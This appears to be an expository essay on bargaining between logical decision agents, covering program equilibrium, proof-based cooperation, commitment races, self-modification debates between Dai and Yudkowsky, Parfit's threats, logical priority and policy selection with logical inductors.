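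Agents that are not copies of each other might still agree if each can inspect the other. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of submitted programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different one.

His first example is a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the two players' programs have identical text and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the deviator gets at most the mutual defection payoff. Preston McAfee and Howard had already described programs that do the same thing in the 1980s.

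A legal contract works in much the same way. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats contracts as conditional commitments, since each party promises to honour the terms provided the other does. Contract law makes a signed contract binding, but the parties still have to agree on its terms.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result about which payoffs equilibria can support. He showed that program equilibria can produce exactly those payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. A set of payoffs is feasible if some combination of strategies, possibly randomised, would produce it. It is individually rational if each player gets at least its threat point, the most it can secure when the others try to minimise its payoff.

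In the proof, all the players submit the same program. It lists each player's part in the intended outcome and a punishment for each player who might deviate. The program checks which player it is acting for and whether the other players' programs match its own text. If they all match, it plays its player's part, so identical programs can make different moves. If one player submitted a different text, the program helps hold that player to their threat point.

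In the division of $10, either agent can hold the other to nothing by demanding the whole sum, so both threat points are zero. A program that enforces a 9/1 split could run as follows:

- If the other text is identical to this one, demand $9 when acting for A and $1 when acting for B.
- Otherwise, demand $10.

If A submits this program, B can do no better than submit it too and collect $1. But swapping the 9 and the 1 gives another program, which supports the opposite split equally well. If A submits the first program and B submits the second, the texts don't match, so both programs demand $10 and both agents get nothing.

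The theorem is more useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the division game. Mutual cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium without readable programs, whereas every pair of demands that sums to exactly $10 in the division game was an equilibrium already. Readable programs add wasteful equilibria, such as one in which each agent demands $3 and punishes the other for asking for more, so the agents have even more to choose from. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* describes later folk theorems that cover correlated play, where players can coordinate their random choices. A and B could then toss a shared coin to decide who gets $9, and each would get $5 on average, but they would still have to agree to submit the program that tosses the coin.

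### Proofs instead of matching text

Comparing texts is also a fragile way to recognise a partner. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a single comment, which doesn't change what the program does, is enough to turn cooperation into defection. Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate with differently written partners without being exploitable.

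The program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, using the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and one might expect both searches to fail.

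Both FairBots find the proofs they are looking for because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let S be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other. If S is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, which makes S true. The axioms are strong enough to prove that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, a suitable system that proves such a conditional about a statement also proves the statement itself. S is therefore provable, and the two FairBots cooperate. The programs can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different logical systems. Versions that search only for proofs up to a certain length also cooperate if the limit is high enough.

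FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but not with an unconditional cooperator.

A similar program could bargain over the $10. Let A's program demand a dollars if it can prove that B will demand no more than 10 − a, and demand the whole $10 otherwise. B's program does the same with b dollars. If a and b sum to at most $10, the argument from Löb's theorem applies, and both programs find their proofs. They split the money evenly if a = b = 5, but they reach a 9/1 split just as reliably if a = 9 and b = 1. If a and b are both 9, neither program can find a proof, because the statement it must prove is false, so both demand $10 and get nothing.

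Proof search removes the regress and lets differently written programs rely on each other, but the designers still have to choose a and b. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge this in their open problems, where they write that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining game. They do not show how to resolve that game. They also caution that their results depend on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly on very long computations.

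A designer also cannot look for the program that does best against every opponent, because no such program exists. For any program A might submit, some possible B accepts $1 from every program except that one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, which makes their equilibria less brittle. But 9/1 and 1/9 are different behaviours, so this robustness does not remove the conflict between an A that prefers one and a B that prefers the other.

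### Ignoring the other side's commitments

Since B's commitment works only by changing what A does, A might try committing to ignore it. Holding out for $9 would then gain B nothing, so B should give way if it foresees A's commitment. But B can likewise commit to ignoring that commitment, and A can do the same in turn.

A small model shows what these extra commitments do. A level-0 agent is a best-responder. A level-1 agent holds out for $9 but gives way to a level-2 agent, which has committed itself to ignore the level-1 agent's holding out. When the levels differ, the higher-level agent gets $9 and the other gets $1. Two level-0 agents split the money evenly, but two level-1 agents or two level-2 agents both hold out and get nothing.

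With only levels 0 and 1, this is a game of Chicken between policies. If level 2 is also available, one equilibrium has A at level 2 and B below it, and another has their positions reversed. The agents have the same reasons to disagree about which equilibrium to play.

The symmetric mixed equilibrium gets worse. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains an agent $9 if its opponent is at level 1 and costs it $1 if its opponent is at level 2. For the agent to be indifferent between the two levels, its opponent must be nine times as likely to be at level 2 as at level 1. Each further level must likewise be nine times as likely as the one below it, while level 1 must be four times as likely as level 0.

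| Highest level available | Chance that each agent chooses it | Chance of a collision | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 64% | $1.80 |
| 2 | 88% | 78% | $1.10 |
| 3 | 89% | 80% | $1.01 |

As more levels become available, the expected payoff falls towards $1, which is what an agent gets by giving way to an opponent that is certain to hold out. If there were no highest level, neither agent would have a best choice, because the other could always go one higher. A program game does have a highest level, and it is easy to reach. A program reaches it by demanding $9 without reading the other program, because it then ignores commitments of every level.

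Holding out gains nothing against an opponent who ignores your policy. In one comment on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, Adam offers Becky 5% without any thought. Becky should take it even if she is updateless, because no policy of hers would have changed the offer. If A and B have both stopped reading each other's policies, neither can win a concession by holding out, and neither will notice in time to settle for the remaining dollar.

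## Can an agent gain by rewriting itself before the bargaining?

An agent that can edit its own code could turn itself into a program that demands $9 without reading the other side's policy. A best-responder would then have to settle for $1. This looks like an improvement on Schelling's bets and deposits, because the agent that might have backed down no longer exists. In August 2009, Wei Dai and Yudkowsky argued about whether a logical decision agent could gain from such self-modification. Dai thought he had found a game in which a timeless agent would do better by turning itself into a causal one.

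### Dai's game

Omega, the stock name in this literature for a powerful and accurate predictor, has built two AIs that run timeless decision theory and cannot rewrite themselves. One wants only paperclips and the other only staples, so neither cares how the other does. A designer supplies a third player. Omega shows the third player's source code to its two AIs, then picks two of the three at random to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither knows which opponent it has drawn. The payoffs are:

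| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the designer submits a causal decision agent, which defects. Each of Omega's two timeless AIs is equally likely to face this agent or the other timeless AI, which will make the same choice it does. If a timeless AI cooperates, it gets 0 half the time and 5 the other half, or 2.5 on average. If it defects, it gets 1 against either opponent. Omega's AIs therefore cooperate, and the causal agent gets 6 whenever it plays. If the designer submits a timeless agent instead, all three cooperate and get 5.

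The designer does better by submitting the causal agent, whichever theory the designer follows. Dai concluded that, if it could, a timeless agent playing in person would first rewrite itself into something that defects. The rules forbid Omega's AIs from doing this. Dai was troubled that the simpler agent does better, and called this the problem of "stupid winners".

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Omega's AIs adopted a policy of defecting whenever the third player was causal. Each AI would then get 1 instead of an average of 2.5. But the causal agent would also get 1, so a designer who foresaw this would submit a timeless agent and get 5. Dai agreed that the game has at least two equilibria if the designer is timeless too, and asked how anyone could choose between them.

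He then changed the game so that the agent plays for itself. Omega's AIs read the agent's code and make their moves, which the agent sees before choosing its own. The AIs can deter the agent from rewriting itself by resolving to defect if it does, but the agent can deter them from that by resolving to rewrite itself anyway.

The same thing happens in the division of $10. Suppose B reads A's code before naming its demand, and A considers turning itself into a program that always demands $9. If B best-responds, A gets $9. But if B's policy is to demand $5 from an agent that has rewritten itself this way, A gets nothing by rewriting and could have had $5 by leaving its code alone. A might resolve to rewrite itself anyway, hoping B will foresee this and drop the policy, while B might keep the policy, hoping A will foresee that and leave its code alone. They are then back in the stalemate of mutual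 precommitment, with self-modification in place of holding out.

### When the other side predicts the change

Yudkowsky's main reply was that a timeless agent should never need to rewrite itself in such a game, because any reason to become a defector is already a reason to defect. Replacing "self-modify" with "play D" (defect) leaves Dai's argument unchanged. The AIs' threat to punish self-modification becomes a threat to defect against an agent that defects.

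Likewise, A does not need to become a program that demands $9 if B can predict what A will do with its present code. B learns the same thing from predicting A's present policy as it would from the new program, so it will respond to both in the same way.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove a version of this claim for updateless agents. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, as in Dai's 2010 revision of his theory. For any policy π that includes self-modification, let eff(π) be the policy with the same outward behaviour but no changes to the code. If π has a robot alter its circuits with a soldering iron, eff(π) has the robot pretend to do so and then act as the altered robot would have.

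The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. A world that penalised a program for being written in C++ instead of Python, for example, would be unfair. Since π and eff(π) behave alike, π cannot be worth more than eff(π). The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, although it may be indifferent.

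An agent can't realistically work out its response to every situation in advance, so Demski and colleagues also consider agents that choose each response separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red on the other occasion, it presses red. It would then gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

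One theorem assumes that the agent never falls into such traps. Another makes narrower assumptions, including that each self-modification changes only one response. The agent in this theorem knows what rule it follows but not what it will eventually do, and it must estimate the value of its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present all their results as sketches.

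The theorems concern one agent whose beliefs about how everyone else will respond are already fixed, so they do not cover bargaining. If A believes that B will give way, A can hold out for $9 without changing its code. B may believe the same about A and also see no reason to rewrite itself. Both agents are then stable in the sense of the theorems, but they get nothing because both hold out.

Fairness is the important assumption for A, because B might treat two agents differently even if they behave alike. For example, B may be unable to follow A's reasoning but able to read a one-line program. Suppose B has a 60% chance of recognising that A's policy is to hold out, and demands $5 if it doesn't recognise this. A then expects $5.40 from holding out with its present code, and $9 if it rewrites itself as the one-line program. Self-modification here makes the commitment visible, as a deposit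 with a friend does. It gains A nothing if B could already see the commitment.

### Who wrote the cardboard?

Yudkowsky compared playing against a causal agent in Dai's game to playing against a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. Timeless agents may still cooperate when some of their opponents are cardboard. With Dai's payoffs, if a share r of the opponents are cardboard and the rest are timeless, cooperating brings 5(1 − r) on average and defecting brings 1, so cooperating is better as long as r is below 80%. The cardboard gets 6 whenever it meets a timeless agent that cooperates, but Yudkowsky did not think this made it smarter or more rational than that agent.

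He admitted that this argument needs care. In the predictor puzzle with the $1,000,000, a piece of cardboard marked "take only the one box" would do better than a causal agent, and there Yudkowsky does count the agent's poor result against it. But someone has to choose to write that on the cardboard rather than something else.

If nobody considered how opponents would respond when writing "D" on the cardboard, its move is independent of what they would do, and they have to take it as given. But the cardboard cannot adapt to anything more complicated. If a designer wrote "D" because they expected timeless agents to cooperate anyway, the move depends on those agents' policy, so the agents have a reason to choose a policy that makes writing "D" a bad choice. Yudkowsky thought Dai's designer was reasoning like a timeless agent about how the others would respond, but simply assumed that its own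 choice came first.

Dai tried to remove the designer by proposing another version of the game, in which Omega creates its AIs after the third player exists and builds that player's code into their beliefs, so that nobody tells them about a designer. Yudkowsky answered that the AIs could infer one. He argued that a causal agent in that position is a distraction, because its designer in effect decided to defect by submitting it. But he also acknowledged that the real gap was in his own theory, which could not determine which decisions come first.

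The source of the demand matters in the same way when B faces a program that always demands $9. Suppose the program's maker fixed that figure years ago for reasons unrelated to B. No policy of B's would have changed the figure, so B should take the $1. Now suppose A wrote the program this morning because it expected B to take the $1. If A had expected B to refuse, it would have written a different program. So B has a reason to be the kind of agent that refuses the $1 in the second case, even though the code is the same in both.

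### Hiding among the originals

Dai replied that "play D" does not capture everything self-modification can do. Omega's AIs see only an agent's current code. An agent that has made itself causal looks the same as one that was always causal, so the AIs cannot treat the two differently. Dai argued that if Omega mostly picks agents that were always causal, the AIs' threat to punish self-modification is not very credible, because they would have to punish those agents too.

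Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that a disguise doesn't prevent others from inferring a plot. If many agents adopt the same disguise, observers will expect it and it will lose its value. The agents would therefore have to decide which of them get to use which disguise. Nesov called these first-mover configurations a limited resource.

Dividing $10 shows how limited the gain from rewriting might be. Suppose B is equally likely to meet any member of a population that includes 90 original programs, which have always demanded $9 and can do nothing else. The rest are logical agents. Each would split the money evenly with B if it kept its own code, but it can instead make itself indistinguishable from the originals.

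B has to choose the same policy for every program that demands $9. Refusing costs B $1 for each original it might meet. But it gains B $4 for each logical agent that would otherwise use the disguise, provided that these agents foresee the refusal and settle for $5 instead. If m agents would use the disguise when B gives way, refusing is better for B when 4m is more than 90. B therefore refuses if m is at least 23 and gives way otherwise.

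If there are only ten logical agents, they can all disguise themselves and take $9. If there are 30, at least eight have to keep their own code, but each would rather be among the 22 who get $9, so the logical agents have to bargain with each other over who gives up the disguise. If they cannot agree, B does best to refuse everyone, and neither the disguised agents nor the originals get anything.

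None of this helps A if B knows A's history. B might have seen A's earlier code, or might know that A's designer builds only logical agents. B can then refuse $1 from A while still accepting it from the originals. Dai thought Nesov's point was a step towards solving bargaining between timeless agents, but still maintained that anyone who was not yet such an agent might prefer not to become one.

### Unusual reasons

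Yudkowsky asked how Omega's two timeless AIs came to be in the game if submitting a causal agent is the sensible choice. Dai had specified them in the rules. If three designers had all followed Dai's reasoning, they would have submitted three causal agents, and each would have got 1 instead of 5.

Yudkowsky thought that an agent might be able to exploit other timeless agents and predictably get away with it, but only for unusual reasons. An agent gains by rewriting itself to demand $9 only if its reasons for doing so do not lead its opponent to do the same. A's argument that B will give way to a program that cannot change its mind is not unusual, because B can make the same argument about A to justify the same change. A and B then both demand $9 and get nothing.

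Yudkowsky also considered whether agents could gain by belonging to a small group. If only a few agents reason in a certain way, their decision to defect barely changes how likely their opponents are to defect, so they might benefit from defecting. But if every small group reasons like this, they all follow the same argument and together form one large group.

An agent cannot escape from a large group by adding randomness to its decisions, because the others have the same motive to add it. Suppose A and B run the same procedure, and each rewrites itself as a program that demands $9 with probability r, independently of the other. One of them may then win $9, but neither can arrange to be the one that does. Their payoffs are the same as those of two bargainers who both try to commit and whose attempts each hold with probability r, so each agent expects less than $5 for any r above zero.

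Yudkowsky thought that independence from other agents can perhaps be preserved or lost, but not created. He suggested that an AI's designers avoid giving it a decision procedure that ties its choices to those of agents it was previously independent of.

Yudkowsky's example of an unusual reason was craziness, such as believing something while admitting that it doesn't follow. He thought that creatures produced by natural selection might manage this, but an agent that worked out the benefits of being crazy would be following an argument that others could follow too. He considered the idea far too dangerous to try in real life. Dai suggested that having little computing power might also count as a kind of crazy reasoning, but Yudkowsky did not think agents should compete to compute less.

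### Parfit's threats

Parfit had considered a human version of self-modification in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined people who are transparent, meaning they cannot deceive each other about their dispositions, and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. He defined a threat as a statement that one will do something worse for both sides unless the other complies. A threat-fulfiller always carries out its threats, but makes them only when it expects to benefit.

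In such a world, anyone could gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller and announcing the change. In one of Parfit's examples, which resembles the division of $10, two people can produce a benefit only by cooperating. One of them can refuse to cooperate unless given the largest share, and the other will give way. Others might go further and use threats of mutual destruction to enslave people.

Parfit's answer was to become a threat-ignorer, someone who disregards threats even when doing so leaves them worse off. A threat-fulfiller has no reason to threaten a known threat-ignorer, since it would have to carry out the threat and harm itself. He thought transparent people would probably do best to keep their promises and ignore threats.

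Timing matters in Parfit's example of two people on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and uses a bomb to enslave the other. The slave can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, but only because the master, foolishly in Parfit's view, has not threatened to ignore such a change.

The remedy is also harder to apply to the $10 than to the bomb. If A threatens to make no deal for less than $9, B can ignore the threat and demand $5. But B is then refusing any deal unless A lowers its demand, and no deal is worse for both of them, so by Parfit's definition B is making a threat too. On the island, the slave asks only to be left alone, so it is clear who is making the threats. When A and B divide a surplus, a rule against giving in to threats doesn't settle which demand is the threat.

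Parfit continued the story to ask whether an act is rational because it comes from a useful disposition. The master forgets that the slave has changed and threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. The former slave ignores the threat, and both die. Parfit thought it had been rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, defended this conclusion against David Gauthier, who held that acts are rational if they come from dispositions that benefit us. Gauthier at first accepted that it was rational to refuse the coconut, but later said that people need not keep a disposition once they know it has failed to make their lives go better. Parfit then supposed that the disposition had once saved the person's life, and that rescuers had just landed on the beach. He argued that acquiring the disposition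 had been worthwhile, but that dying for it now would make no sense.

A bargainer would like to be committed only part of the time. A gains from its commitment to $9 while B is choosing a policy, but would like to drop it if B turns out to be holding out as well. A gains nothing from a commitment that B expects it to drop. A permanent change to A's code may therefore be worth more than a temporary one, but A also loses more from it if B has made one too.

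### Decision theory as a list of commitments

Some people accept most of logical decision theory's advice but think the theory is better understood as being about which commitments to make. On this view, an agent should make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. It will then pay the driver who rescued it from the desert, and it will refuse a blackmailer who threatens only people expected to pay. Supporters of this view don't have to claim that these acts are rational at the time or that they change the past, only that the agent benefits from having made the commitment.

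This removes much of the disagreement with critics such as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Functional decision theory can recommend refusing, because a person known to refuse would probably not have been threatened. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the threat has already arrived and can no longer be avoided. He agrees, though, that it makes sense to ask what sort of agent an engineer should build to do well over its lifetime, and that purely selfish agents might do better with functional decision theory in a world like ours.

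Some readers replied that a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who was going to refuse, so the damaging case cannot arise. Schwarz answered that he meant a predictor that is very reliable but sometimes wrong. Another reader objected that functional decision theory can then recommend paying. Suppose refusal costs the victim $100,000, and the blackmailer makes the threat with probability e even to people it expects to refuse. Someone disposed to refuse loses 100,000e dollars on average, while someone disposed to pay always faces the threat and loses $1. Paying is the better disposition if e is above one in 100,000. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on how reliable the blackmailer is, but noted that if it is reliable enough, the theory still recommends that a blackmailed victim accept ruin rather than pay $1.

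He also points out that an engineer could get similar behaviour by changing what a causal agent wants. If accepting less than $9 hurts B's pride as much as losing $9 would, B will refuse a smaller share by ordinary causal reasoning. One reader complained that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy, but that distinction makes little difference to the bargaining. If A has the same pride as B, both demand $9 and get nothing, although neither is a logical decision agent.

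The general commitment does not resolve the stalemate either. It requires A to demand $9 if B would have given way and to take $1 if B would have held out regardless, and B's requirements depend on A in the same way. Neither can work out what its commitment requires until something determines which of them has to take the other's policy as given.

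## What does it mean to decide first logically, and does thinking less help?

A's decision has logical priority over B's if B's decision depends on A's but not the reverse. A is then earlier in logical time, even if it acts later. Suppose the surplus is $10. A's program demands $9 without reading anything, while B's program works out what A's will demand and asks for the rest. Even if B submits its demand on Monday and A submits on Friday, B will still ask for $1.

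We can tell which program's output depends on the other's by changing one program and checking whether the other's output changes. If A's program demanded $6 instead of $9, B's would demand $4. But if we replaced B's program with one that always demands $5, A's would still demand $9.

B's output can depend on A's even if B's program never runs A's. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* also counts looser logical relationships, such as one program always returning the first bit of another's output, or matching the other only on some inputs. Even if B worked out only whether A's demand is above $5, B's own demand would still depend on A's.

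In the hitchhiker's problem, the driver decides in the desert, hours before the passenger reaches the cash machine. But the driver's decision depends on what the passenger's procedure returns at the machine, so the passenger comes first logically despite acting later. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the agent thinks it foolish to imagine its act changing while the procedure that a good predictor has examined stays the same, which doesn't require a signal to travel back in time. The ultimatum game can work the same way. A makes its offer before B replies, but if A knows that B refuses anything below $9, the offer depends on B's policy.

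Some decisions have no logical order. Two programs that demand fixed sums without reading anything are independent of each other. Two copies of the same program both depend on the procedure they share, so neither comes before the other. If each program tries to respond to the other, the dependence is circular.

### The number-writing game

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) discuss a version of the $10 game that they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. A person plays against an updateless agent that can fully simulate the person, and each writes down a demand from 0 to 10.

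The person doesn't know exactly how the agent works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. They reason that if they write 9, the agent will predict this and write 1, so they write 9.

The agent simulates the person, including this reasoning, and finds that the person will write 9. The agent's most profitable reply is 1, so it writes 1 and the person leaves with $9.

Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor loses. They compare the person's inability to predict the agent to a first-mover advantage. The person knows only a general fact about the agent, which stays the same whichever number the agent writes. The agent knows the person's actual number and can only choose its own number in response, so the agent's number depends on the person's but not the reverse.

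If the person knew that the agent could not predict anyone, they would have no reason to expect it to write 1. Both might then write 5, and the agent would earn $4 more than it does as a powerful predictor.

Predicting well hurts the agent in this way only because it also best-responds to its prediction. The person has heard that the agent predicts well, assumes it will give way, and writes 9. If the person had heard that the agent always writes 5, their best choice would be to write 5 too, and the agent's foresight would not hurt it. The agent misses this because it takes the simulated 9 as given and considers only which number earns the most against it. As with the cardboard in Dai's game, it matters whether the person wrote 9 because they expected the agent to give way.

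### Agent Simulates Predictor

The AI researcher Gary Drescher described the general form of this problem, called Agent Simulates Predictor. It modifies the predictor puzzle, in which a box contains $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected the agent to leave a further $1,000 behind. In this version, the box is closed, but the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and work out what is inside.

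Once the agent has simulated the predictor, it can gain an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, whether the closed box is full or empty. The predictor cannot run the agent's long calculation, but it can follow this argument, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor might have taken only the closed box and found $1,000,000 in it.

A 2015 post, *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, works through two formal versions. Both use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the stronger axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. The predictor tries to prove what the agent will do, and fills the box if it proves that the agent takes only that box. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, and acts as soon as it can prove that some action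 leads to the payoff it is considering.

Suppose the predictor can search every proof in Peano arithmetic, while the agent can search only ZFC proofs up to a certain length. The predictor's search is too long for the agent to simulate, but the agent's stronger axioms give it a short proof that it takes only the box exactly when the predictor proves that it does. The agent can therefore prove that taking only the box brings $1,000,000, so it does and gets the money.

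If the two searches are swapped, the agent can trace the predictor's entire limited search, so it can prove what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both brings $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, the best payoff it can prove is the $1,000 it gets by taking both. The predictor's stronger axioms give it a short proof that the agent takes both in either case, so it leaves the box empty.

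These cases differ in computing power and in what the agent can prove. When the agent loses, it cannot prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. One reader commented that the agent might therefore be right to take both boxes. In the other case, the agent knows less about what is in the box but has better reason to trust the predictor.

### A calculation that ends cooperation

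In 2009, Dai described a related problem, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which A chooses first and B sees A's choice before making its own. A and B reason similarly, though not identically. This example uses the payoffs from Dai's game with Omega, where each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

Before B sees A's move, B's own choice is evidence about what A will do. Once B has seen the move, its choice no longer provides any such evidence, and B gets one point more by defecting, whatever A did. An updateless B instead follows the policy that looked best before it saw A's move, when their choices were still correlated, which allows both to cooperate.

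If B has enough computing power to simulate A perfectly, it can calculate A's move without observing it. An updateless agent of this kind ignores only what it observes, so B still takes the result of its calculation into account. Once B has done the calculation, the correlation is gone and B defects. A can expect this without simulating B, provided it knows that B can simulate A and what B will conclude from doing so. A therefore defects as well, and each gets 1 instead of 5. The extra power harms both players here, whereas in the number-writing game the agent's extra power at least benefits the person.

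Others in the discussion questioned whether B's simulation would give it a definite answer. If A's move depends on B's, B might learn only how A responds to each thing B could do. Dai replied that B can keep simulating A until A runs out of time and has to choose. B might also avoid brute-force simulation by proving general facts about A's program. But in Dai's theory, a separate part of the agent works out the logical consequences of each choice, and the agent does not choose how. If that part simulates A, the agent is stuck with the result. Dai added this to his list of unsolved problems.

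### The dispute over computing power

These cases suggest that an agent might do better with less computing power. Dai argued that an agent that lacks computing power seems to move logically first, provided its opponent knows of the limitation. This was part of his worry about "stupid winners".

Yudkowsky thought that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always use less. He thought it should never regret knowing more either, because it can always act as it would have with less knowledge. An agent that regrets either would rather be a different kind of agent, and he took this as a sign that something is wrong with its decision theory.

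In the number-writing game, thinking less helps the agent only if the person takes this into account. The agent could decline to simulate the person and write 9. But the person, having heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, would still write 9, and both would get nothing.

Dai also pointed out that a timeless agent's decision to use less power may be correlated with its opponent's. Suppose A and B can each stop thinking early and demand $9, or keep thinking and best-respond to what they learn. If one stops and the other continues, the one that stops gets $9 and the other gets $1. If both stop, they get nothing, and if both continue, assume that they split the money evenly. Let c be the probability that the other makes the same choice. An agent then expects

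9(1 − c) from stopping, and 5c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 4c from continuing.

Stopping is better when c is below 8/13, or about 62%. Above that, the agent should continue, because its decision to stop makes it too likely that the other agent will stop too. An agent that never had the power to continue isn't making this choice, so its opponent has no matching decision to make and can take the $1. That is why Dai distinguished between lacking computing power and deciding not to use it.

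Years later, Dai suggested that this correlation might discourage agents from racing to think as little as possible. But he did not like having to rely on such reasoning to decide how long an AI should think before committing.

Yudkowsky considered computing power a distraction from the real contest, which was over whose decision depended on the other's. He argued that an agent using timeless decision theory needs very little computing power in a simple problem where the dependencies are already worked out. The agent's model of its opponent contains a model of the agent itself, but the agent doesn't have to calculate what that inner copy will do. It assumes each of its possible decisions in turn, which avoids an endless series of models within models. An agent too weak to do even this could not use the theory at all.

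He agreed that being logically second usually seemed bad. In Chicken, for example, a driver who is logically second lets the other throw out the steering wheel and get away with it. But he argued that if both players want to be logically first, probably neither will be, and the solution will not involve a fixed logical order.

This is a good reason to doubt that A can assume it comes first when B is in the same position, but it doesn't give them a way to divide the money. One suggestion was that they might randomise, as players do when they choose simultaneously, but that would return A and B to the mixed equilibrium, which pays each only $1.80.

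Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory to satisfy his principle about computing power. He had not proved that his own theory did, though he was not convinced that it failed. Soares and Fallenstein later used the number-writing game as an example in which one formal version of updateless decision theory fails to satisfy the principle.

### When it is better to be second

Yudkowsky asked for examples in which the logically second player has the advantage, and other participants gave several. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows the other's move always wins. A general benefits from knowing the enemy's plan. A buyer and a seller who are both unsure what something is worth may each want the other to name a price first, because that price could reveal what the other knows.

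The value of going first depends on how the other player's best reply affects you. Let r(a) be the other player's best reply to your move a, and let u(a, r(a)) be what you then get. The most you can get by going first is the maximum of u(a, r(a)) over your possible moves. In the $10 game, the best reply to a demand of a dollars is to ask for 10 − a, for any a up to $9. You then get what you demanded, so your best demand is $9. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to any move is the one that beats it, so you lose if you go first.

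| | Logically first | Logically second | No order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dividing $10** | $9 | $1 | $5 each if both expect an even split, nothing if both demand $9 |
| **Rock-paper-scissors for $1** | lose $1 | win $1 | $0 on average |

Going first helps in bargaining because the best reply to a large demand is a small one. It helps only if the other agent learns of the demand and responds to it.

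Computing power has the opposite effect in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who can simulate the other wins. Each player therefore wants its own move to be too hard to calculate, whereas in the $10 game A wants B to know that it will demand $9. One participant imagined a rock-paper-scissors tournament in which programs can read each other's code and have equal computing time. Each program could start from a random number and keep applying a scrambling function until its time was nearly up, then use the result to choose a move. No shortcut through this calculation is known, so an opponent with the same amount of time could not work out the move before choosing its own.

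### Choosing when to fix a policy

Later work on this problem uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them, and revises these probabilities as it runs. For example, it might put a 10% chance on a distant digit of pi being 7 until it has time to calculate that digit. The algorithm works like a market in which simulated traders buy and sell bets on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. No trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss.

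In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski proposes running the inductor in two stages. The agent first runs it briefly and uses the resulting early beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for longer and acts on what it learns, but only as the policy directs.

This lets the agent succeed in Agent Simulates Predictor. If the early stage is short enough, the predictor has time to simulate it and learn which policy the agent will choose. At that stage, the agent does not know what is in the closed box, but it can see that the contents depend on its policy. It therefore chooses to leave the $1,000 behind, and keeps to this policy even after working out what the box contains.

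The result depends on how the predictor responds. Suppose it fills the box whenever it predicts at least a 95% chance that the agent will leave the $1,000. The agent can then take both the box and the $1,000 slightly less than 5% of the time. This adds almost $50 to its average winnings without affecting what is in the box.

The difficulty is when the agent chooses its policy. The predictor in the earlier example tosses a coin and either asks for $1,000 or rewards an agent that would have paid. It could instead use a digit of pi, asking for the money if the digit is even. If the agent chooses its policy before it can calculate the digit, paying still looks like a good policy, but if it has already found that the digit is even, it will refuse to pay.

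A shorter early stage would protect the agent from digits that are easier to calculate, but it would leave the agent with worse beliefs about everything else. Demski admits that he has no principled way to set the length, and calls the method "a dirty trick". He presents it as the best trick then available because it handles several problems at once, though it fails on some others.

The bargaining version has the same difficulty. If B chooses its policy after calculating that A will demand $9, it takes the remaining $1. By choosing earlier, B may be able to settle on a policy that A would respond to, but it may not yet know whether A responds to B's policy at all. If A's program demands $9 without reading B's, and B has already decided to insist on $5, B gets nothing.

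### Why updatelessness about calculations is harder

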